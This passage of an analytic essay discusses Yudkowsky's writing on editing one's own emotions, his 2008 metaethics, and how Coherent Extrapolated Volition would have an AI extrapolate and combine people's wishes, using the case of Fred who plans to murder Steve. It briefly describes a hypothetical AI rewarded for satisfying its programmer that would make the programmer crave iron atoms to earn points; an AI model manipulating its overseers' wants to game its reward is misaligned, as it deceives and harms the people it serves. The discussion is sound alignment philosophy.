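If a surgeon could remove the pleasure in power, Yudkowsky would seem to have an easy choice, since he already rejects the feeling and thinks it makes people abuse their positions. The surgery should therefore raise his expected *U* if it removes that pleasure and changes nothing else.

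He explains why it might not in "Growing Up is Hard", a Fun Theory post that LessWrong dates to 4 January 2009. He argues that every part of the brain depends on the surrounding parts working in a certain way. His example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which children are extremely sociable and lack the normal fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon explains some of this by the relative size of brain regions. Other regions have shrunk, so signals from the frontal cortex, including certain social emotions, dominate even though it is not enlarged. Removing the pleasure in power might similarly change the balance among the remaining motives. A person who lost the wish to dominate others could also lose the nerve to speak up against someone who does.

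In *Algernon's Law*, a younger Yudkowsky (1996) proposed a broader rule about enhancement, that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage", because evolution would otherwise probably have made it already. But a commenter on "Growing Up is Hard" pointed out that evolution was optimising for the number of children people had in the Stone Age, which is not what people today want from an enhancement. This objection applies to the pleasure in power, which Yudkowsky thinks spread because it helped rulers leave more descendants. He might gladly accept fewer descendants in exchange for losing it. The worry about dependent parts is a better reason for caution.

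Removing grief is harder to judge, even if the surgery works perfectly. Yudkowsky counts grief at a death as part of himself, and someone who no longer felt it might do less to prevent deaths. He should probably refuse the surgery, given his present values. But he also thinks the world contains too much suffering, and a person in mourning might reasonably give that more weight than he does.

In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considers the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering and replace it with a motivational system based on degrees of bliss. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably possible. He notes that people born without the ability to feel pain have to check themselves for cuts and burns, but guesses that an urge that doesn't hurt could do the same job as pain. Still, he prefers to remove only the kind of pain that destroys people, or to make people harder to damage, so that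 the world would have "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people".

He isn't sure this preference would last. A child who grew up in that milder world would see it as normal, and might want to abolish broken hearts next. Yudkowsky wonders whether he favours keeping some pain only because that would change less of what he knows. He and the child could both apply the Gandhi rule correctly and reach different answers, because they would start from different values.

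Yudkowsky says he would make the remaining edit, which is to remove the distance between himself and his emotions. This would restore joy and grief that he approves of. But if the same observing that dulls his joy also lets him sit still while a surge of pleasure passes, removing the distance would also take away some of the stability he says he would choose first. To keep that stability, he would need an edit that strengthened only the feelings he endorses.

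Such an edit would also make his mistakes more permanent. The same edit would have left Huck with a stronger sense of duty to return Jim to slavery and only a faint sympathy for him. A person who feels distant from every emotion at least hasn't given the approved ones an extra advantage.

He might not notice the mistake afterwards, either. *Changing Emotions* calls emotions some of the most dangerous things to meddle with: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." Yudkowsky's main example is a man who has his brain remade as a woman's, intending to change back later. Yudkowsky asks why the woman who now exists should follow the man's old wish. A transgender woman objected in the comments that the post assumes gendered behaviour is hard-wired from birth. Even if she is right, the question about changing back remains, because it arises for any edit that alters what a person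 wants.

The reader who advocated changing what the brain produces had once worried that losing negative emotions would make a person less human, but reported, partly as a joke, having since removed that worry as well. The reader's present contentment can't show whether the worry was sound, because the reader no longer has it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, could press "Undo" as a teenager because he still wanted what he had lost.

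A commenter on "Growing Up is Hard" observed that people's values also change without any surgery, and that people are usually pleased with the result. Another replied that a person who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret it either. Ordinary changes have some protection that an edit lacks, because they mostly happen slowly, while friends who haven't changed can object and the person can still understand the objection.

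### Choosing a character

Yudkowsky returned to deliberately shaping his own mind in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, posted on LessWrong on 7 December 2025. By then journalists were asking how he coped with believing that the end of the world was approaching. He says that he treats himself as a character he is writing, and that going mad in the face of doom would be a boring cliché. He began doing this at about age nine, when he decided not to become Raistlin Majere, a gifted and embittered wizard in a series of fantasy novels. He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about his own feelings, and he simply decides to stay sane.

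He explains the last method with the example of getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments, puts the picture where his brain keeps its plans for movement, and lets it happen. The picture feels like a prediction, but he chooses to treat it as a plan because it leads him to get up. Similarly, he avoids expecting to break down in the future, since he thinks people do some crazy things because they expect to.

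This is a mild form of self-modification, because Yudkowsky is changing what his mind will do by default, not just resisting an urge when it comes. In 2008, he said people should accept or reject parts of themselves according to what they ought to be. He now also considers taste and dignity, for example when he finds the mad prophet badly written.

Yudkowsky remains wary of deeper changes. He writes that a hand on a hot stove hurts no matter what the person expects, and he knows of no simple way to switch off suffering. He hasn't looked for a complicated way because he doesn't trust it to end well. He also thinks that if someone behaves strangely because their brain has started underproducing a neurotransmitter, medication is probably easier and more effective than clearer thinking.

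Yudkowsky sounds more settled about passion than he did in 2008. He writes that having dramatic feelings is not mostly what he is about, and that this is partly how he came to be "not much made of them". Someone can refuse to dramatise a feeling and still feel it just as strongly, and he doesn't say whether the distance he once regretted has shrunk. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, found the advice useful against his own tendency to melodrama. Yudkowsky doubted that it would help many people.

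Several commenters thought that sanity required more than avoiding drama. One wrote that people might not know what a sane response to the end of the world was, because it would be so unlike anything they had prepared for. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's contempt for the journalists kept him steady by letting him dismiss what they had to offer, and that one of them might have been giving him a real chance to influence the public debate. If so, his stability could deprive him of information as well as passion, and he would find it harder to notice the missing information.

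## From endorsing one's own desires to Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky says in the post that he does better at feeling his own joy and grief "now that my metaethics are straightened out". He had worked them out publicly that summer in a series of posts, which argued that a feeling needs no approval from outside human nature because examining it with the rest of the mind is enough. Four years earlier, he had published Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), a plan for an advanced AI that would predict the results of such examination for all of humanity. The post doesn't mention CEV, so any comparison between the two is an interpretation.

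### A feeling needs no outside licence

In "Rebelling Within Nature" (July 2008), Yudkowsky describes a mistake he made after reading about evolutionary psychology at about 15. He concluded that he should correct for whatever evolution had done to his emotions, one piece at a time. He could see why evolution would favour people who want power for the good of their tribe, or who want to help in ways that make them famous, so he classed both desires as distortions. He never classed the basic wish to help people as a distortion, although evolution explains that too.

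If Yudkowsky had applied his rule consistently, he would have had nothing left to judge by, because evolution also produced the sense that "it evolved" is a poor justification and the taste for simple moral principles. He writes, "If you really try to unwind outside the system, you'll unwind your unwinders." He came to think that the origin of motherly love counts neither for nor against it, and that people should ask whether it seems good, considering what it does.

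A commenter suggested that deeper goals can overrule shallower ones. Yudkowsky replied that "there is no ordering of overrides" and that the whole mind judges each part, with every part contributing its weight.

*The Meaning of Right*, from late July 2008, explains the standard by which the whole mind judges. Yudkowsky holds that "right" stands for an enormous question defined by a person's values: did everyone survive, are people happy, do they control their own lives, and so on. Nobody can write the question out in full. It includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them, so their present values only approximate the answer. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but it would not become right, because the question is whether anyone was killed, regardless of what he wants.

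The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, and replied in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (August 2008) by comparing two calculators. One is built to calculate 2 + 3. The other is built to calculate what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any number it displays is correct. He likened people to the first calculator because they can get the answer wrong.

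An AI told to do whatever its programmer wants is like the other calculator. In Yudkowsky's example, it earns 20 points for 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 points for 30 units of something the programmer wants strongly. This gives the AI a reason to make the programmer crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supply it.

Ord asked where the fixed question comes from, and whether a person whose preferences change means something new by "should" or was wrong either before or after the change. Yudkowsky allows that arguments can change people's values, and even what they count as an argument, as long as the changes come from the same starting point. But the murder pill also acts on a mind with that starting point. He needs a way to distinguish persuasion from tampering, and the fixed question can't easily provide one if it is partly defined by what would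 persuade the person.

The account explains how people can be wrong about their own values. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky denies that people have direct and reliable access to what their own morality implies. So Huck Finn could sincerely condemn his sympathy for Jim and still be wrong by his own standards.

Yudkowsky hoped that people who had rejected parts of themselves because of a strange theory could now "welcome back all the parts of themselves that they once exiled". This did not mean approving of every feeling. If a man says that his disgust at interracial marriage is a moral intuition, Yudkowsky replies that people don't have to obey their intuitions. The man has to weigh his disgust against other arguments, such as the argument that the marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. By October, Yudkowsky could similarly reject the pleasure of power without any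 general reason to distrust the joy of helping someone.

"Inner Goodness", the follow-up to the post, starts with people who think of themselves as evil. Some of them see morality as the list of things their parents forbade, and rebel by doing those things. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Inner Goodness*, Yudkowsky answers that morality is something a person wants, not an obligation weighing them down. On this view, a man who disowns his cruelty is putting one of his own desires above another, not submitting to an outside authority, and he still has to decide which desire should win.

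### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what someone wants at a deeper level than what they ask for. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He included the last condition because people's values develop through living and arguing with others. The AI would act where the resulting wishes converged and agreed, and could rewrite its own procedure if people would want that. Two more conditions are closer to the 2008 post.

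Yudkowsky defines Coherent Extrapolated Volition partly as what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". He distinguishes the "human", which is what people are, from the "humane", which is what people, being human, wish they were. His pleasure at the thought of power was human, and his wish not to be moved by it was humane. When the AI works out what someone wants, it should include that person's wish to be better.

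The other condition is that the AI extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". A person's volition should take into account only the desires and traits that the person would want it to. The AI would determine whether Fred wants a particular desire included before working out what his volition implies about the world. This makes drawing the post's border around "me" a step in a procedure, which leaves out the desires a person disowns. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2004, "I do not accept new parts of myself blindly, when I discover them," a sentence that would fit in the later post.

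Yudkowsky applies the conditions to a harder case. Fred has decided to murder Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that no such beings exist. When it models Fred with less hatred, it finds that he would repudiate the murder and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, even though Fred has decided to do it.

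Yudkowsky has three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Someone might not want a banana if they got one, and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

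Yudkowsky places the conclusion about Steve at medium distance. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would consider the distance short, because Fred's regret over the murder after losing his hatred would seem like his regret after opening the wrong box. But whether Fred would regret the murder depends on which of his feelings the AI reduces, whereas the diamond is in box B whatever he feels.

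### A person now and a predicted person

In both the post and CEV, second-order desires determine which desires count. In the post, a person applies this test to their own mind and can later change their answer, whereas under CEV a machine applies it to a prediction of the person. Relying on a prediction fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's statement that the border of the self is "not predicted so much as chosen". He had partly allowed for this problem in 2004, when he said that if the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open and wait.

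Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in a way he would not allow a friend to. He argues that people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to interfere, so someone helping a friend, Fred, should stop at the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky could refuse to help Fred murder Steve because of his own ethics, but he couldn't claim to be following Fred's wishes if Fred protested.

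CEV also has to combine the wishes of billions of people. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so CEV is not a simple vote. Yudkowsky considered giving everyone their own extrapolated wish instead, but objected that this would permanently fix the programmers' rules for how people's wishes affect one another, whereas a collective system could later switch to an individual one.

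His other objection is that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating its mind alone might produce a strange super-infant. The post's test has the same limit, because it works only for someone who can already reflect.

### Which part edits first

Yudkowsky later wrote *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* for Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. The entry lists greater self-knowledge and self-control among the ways to extrapolate a person. He acknowledges there that self-control raises the more general problem of "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts".

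Fred's case shows why this matters. Suppose he wishes he didn't hate Steve, but also wishes he were less squeamish, because his scruple about killing from hatred keeps him from acting. Now each side of him wants to edit the other, and it can do so only while it still exists. The result depends on which edit the AI models first:

| First edit | What remains | Effect of the other edit | Does Fred want Steve dead? |
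|---|---|---|---|
| The scruple removes the hatred | The scruple | None, because no hatred remains to make it | No |
| The hatred removes the scruple | The hatred | None, because no scruple remains to make it | Yes |

The two edits do not commute, meaning that the result depends on which comes first. Each order ends at its own fixed point, where further editing changes nothing. The gentle Fred is horrified by his old plan, and the ruthless Fred is embarrassed by his old weakness. Each approves of himself on reflection, and learning more facts about Steve would not necessarily make them agree.

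Yudkowsky's own Fred is less evenly balanced. He has a moral belief about hatred but no stated wish to be ruthless, and he covers his hatred with a story about protecting others. These are good reasons to start with the scruple. Other people may differ. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* imagined that someone who could make small changes to their own values, and who thought the other side evil, might come to dislike any empathy they felt for it. Suppressing that empathy could turn the person into an extremist. A Fred like this would remove his scruple first and think the change was a moral improvement.

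The AI could ask Fred beforehand which desires he wants included, but it would have to decide which version of Fred to ask. Yudkowsky's answer to the commenter in July 2008 suggests asking the whole of the present Fred at once. The AI then wouldn't have to choose which part goes first, but it would have to decide how much weight each part gets. Fred's hatred might outweigh his other desires if the weights depend on intensity, and Huck's loyalty to the slave owner might outweigh his sympathy for Jim if they depend on settled conviction.

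In 2004, Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He hoped the AI could survey them and find one that stood out. If it couldn't, his response was "okay. Whatever," as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That response is reasonable if all the endpoints are nice, but in one of Fred's endpoints, Steve is dead.

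### Critics of idealised selves

Philosophers had argued for years about similar theories, which define what is good for someone by what a fully informed version of them would want. Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), doubted that one person could appreciate every possible life from the inside, because living one life may destroy the traits needed to appreciate another. She also asked why the reactions of the fully informed person, who would be so changed, should have authority over the actual one. Fred could likewise object that the gentle Fred is a stranger who no longer feels what he feels.

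CEV has a partial answer, because Fred himself wishes to become more like the gentle Fred. That wish connects the prediction to him in a way that extra information alone would not. But the ruthless Fred would be connected to him in the same way if the present Fred also wishes he were less squeamish.

David Enoch raised a different problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). People usually improve the conditions for a judgment to make it more accurate, as when someone takes a coat into daylight to see what colour it is. Someone who holds that idealised desires make things good can't give this reason, because on that view there is no prior fact about what is good for better conditions to reveal. They have to justify their choice of conditions in some other way.

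A wiser Fred would answer Yudkowsky's fixed question more accurately, but that may not settle whether the AI should begin with Fred's scruple or his hatred. Yudkowsky includes in the question the arguments that would move Fred, and on Arbital he identifies what is right with extrapolated volition. If the extrapolation helps to define the correct answer, the AI can't choose a starting point by asking which one leads to that answer, because the answer partly depends on where the AI starts.

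In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), Joe Carlsmith was sympathetic to asking what one would want on reflection. But he argued that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may give different results, and that perhaps none has special authority. At some point people may have to decide what to value instead of discovering it. This is compatible with the 2008 post, where Yudkowsky already says that people choose the border of the self. It is a bigger problem for CEV, because the AI must use some procedure before Fred has decided.

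### Acting where the extrapolations agree

The most promising reply is that the AI doesn't have to settle every disagreement. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings. Similarly, it could model both orders for Fred and act for him only where the results agree. Both Freds may still want the diamond, but they disagree about Steve, so the AI has no instruction from Fred to kill him.

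This protects Steve without establishing which Fred is the real one. To decide whether to stop Fred if he picks up a knife, though, the AI would have to rely on the wishes of Steve and everyone else.

How much people would agree about after reflection is uncertain. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued in "Convergence and Compromise" (2025) that people are unlikely to converge widely on the right moral view, and considered how far bargaining could make up for this. Bargaining has dangers of its own, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 addition to the entry on Arbital, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would all create heaven, the expected value for one of them is

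0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would be better off giving up the whole future to prevent hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. This bargaining power also makes the order of edits more important, because an extrapolation that preserves hatred could create the people who hold it.

Another reply is to trust distant predictions less. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious about a distant future self's "yes" and listen carefully for its "no". If people's far-future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill present lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying it. In Fred's case, this caution favours the gentle Fred's objection to the murder over the ruthless Fred's demand for it. The ruthless Fred might also object to losing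 his hatred. The AI could then leave the feeling alone and still refuse to act on it, much as Yudkowsky did with his own surge of pleasure.

He was less sure of these rules within two days of writing them. He decided they might belong in a society people could choose later, and feared that building them in from the start would make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

Yudkowsky also wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer when spread and muddle grew too high. But each order of edits gives a clear and predictable answer about Steve, so an AI that tried only one order would have no reason to stop.

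Yudkowsky's last reply is to leave CEV for a later AI. He says on Arbital that it is too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, partly because terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" already depend on values. The first system should instead do a limited task that removes the immediate danger. Waiting would give people time to test different orders, but he warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

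In 2004, Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar, as many Americans of 1800 would have rejected the America of 2000. A judge shown both versions of Fred would also have to use their own values to choose between them, as the liberals and conservatives did with the torn Christian.
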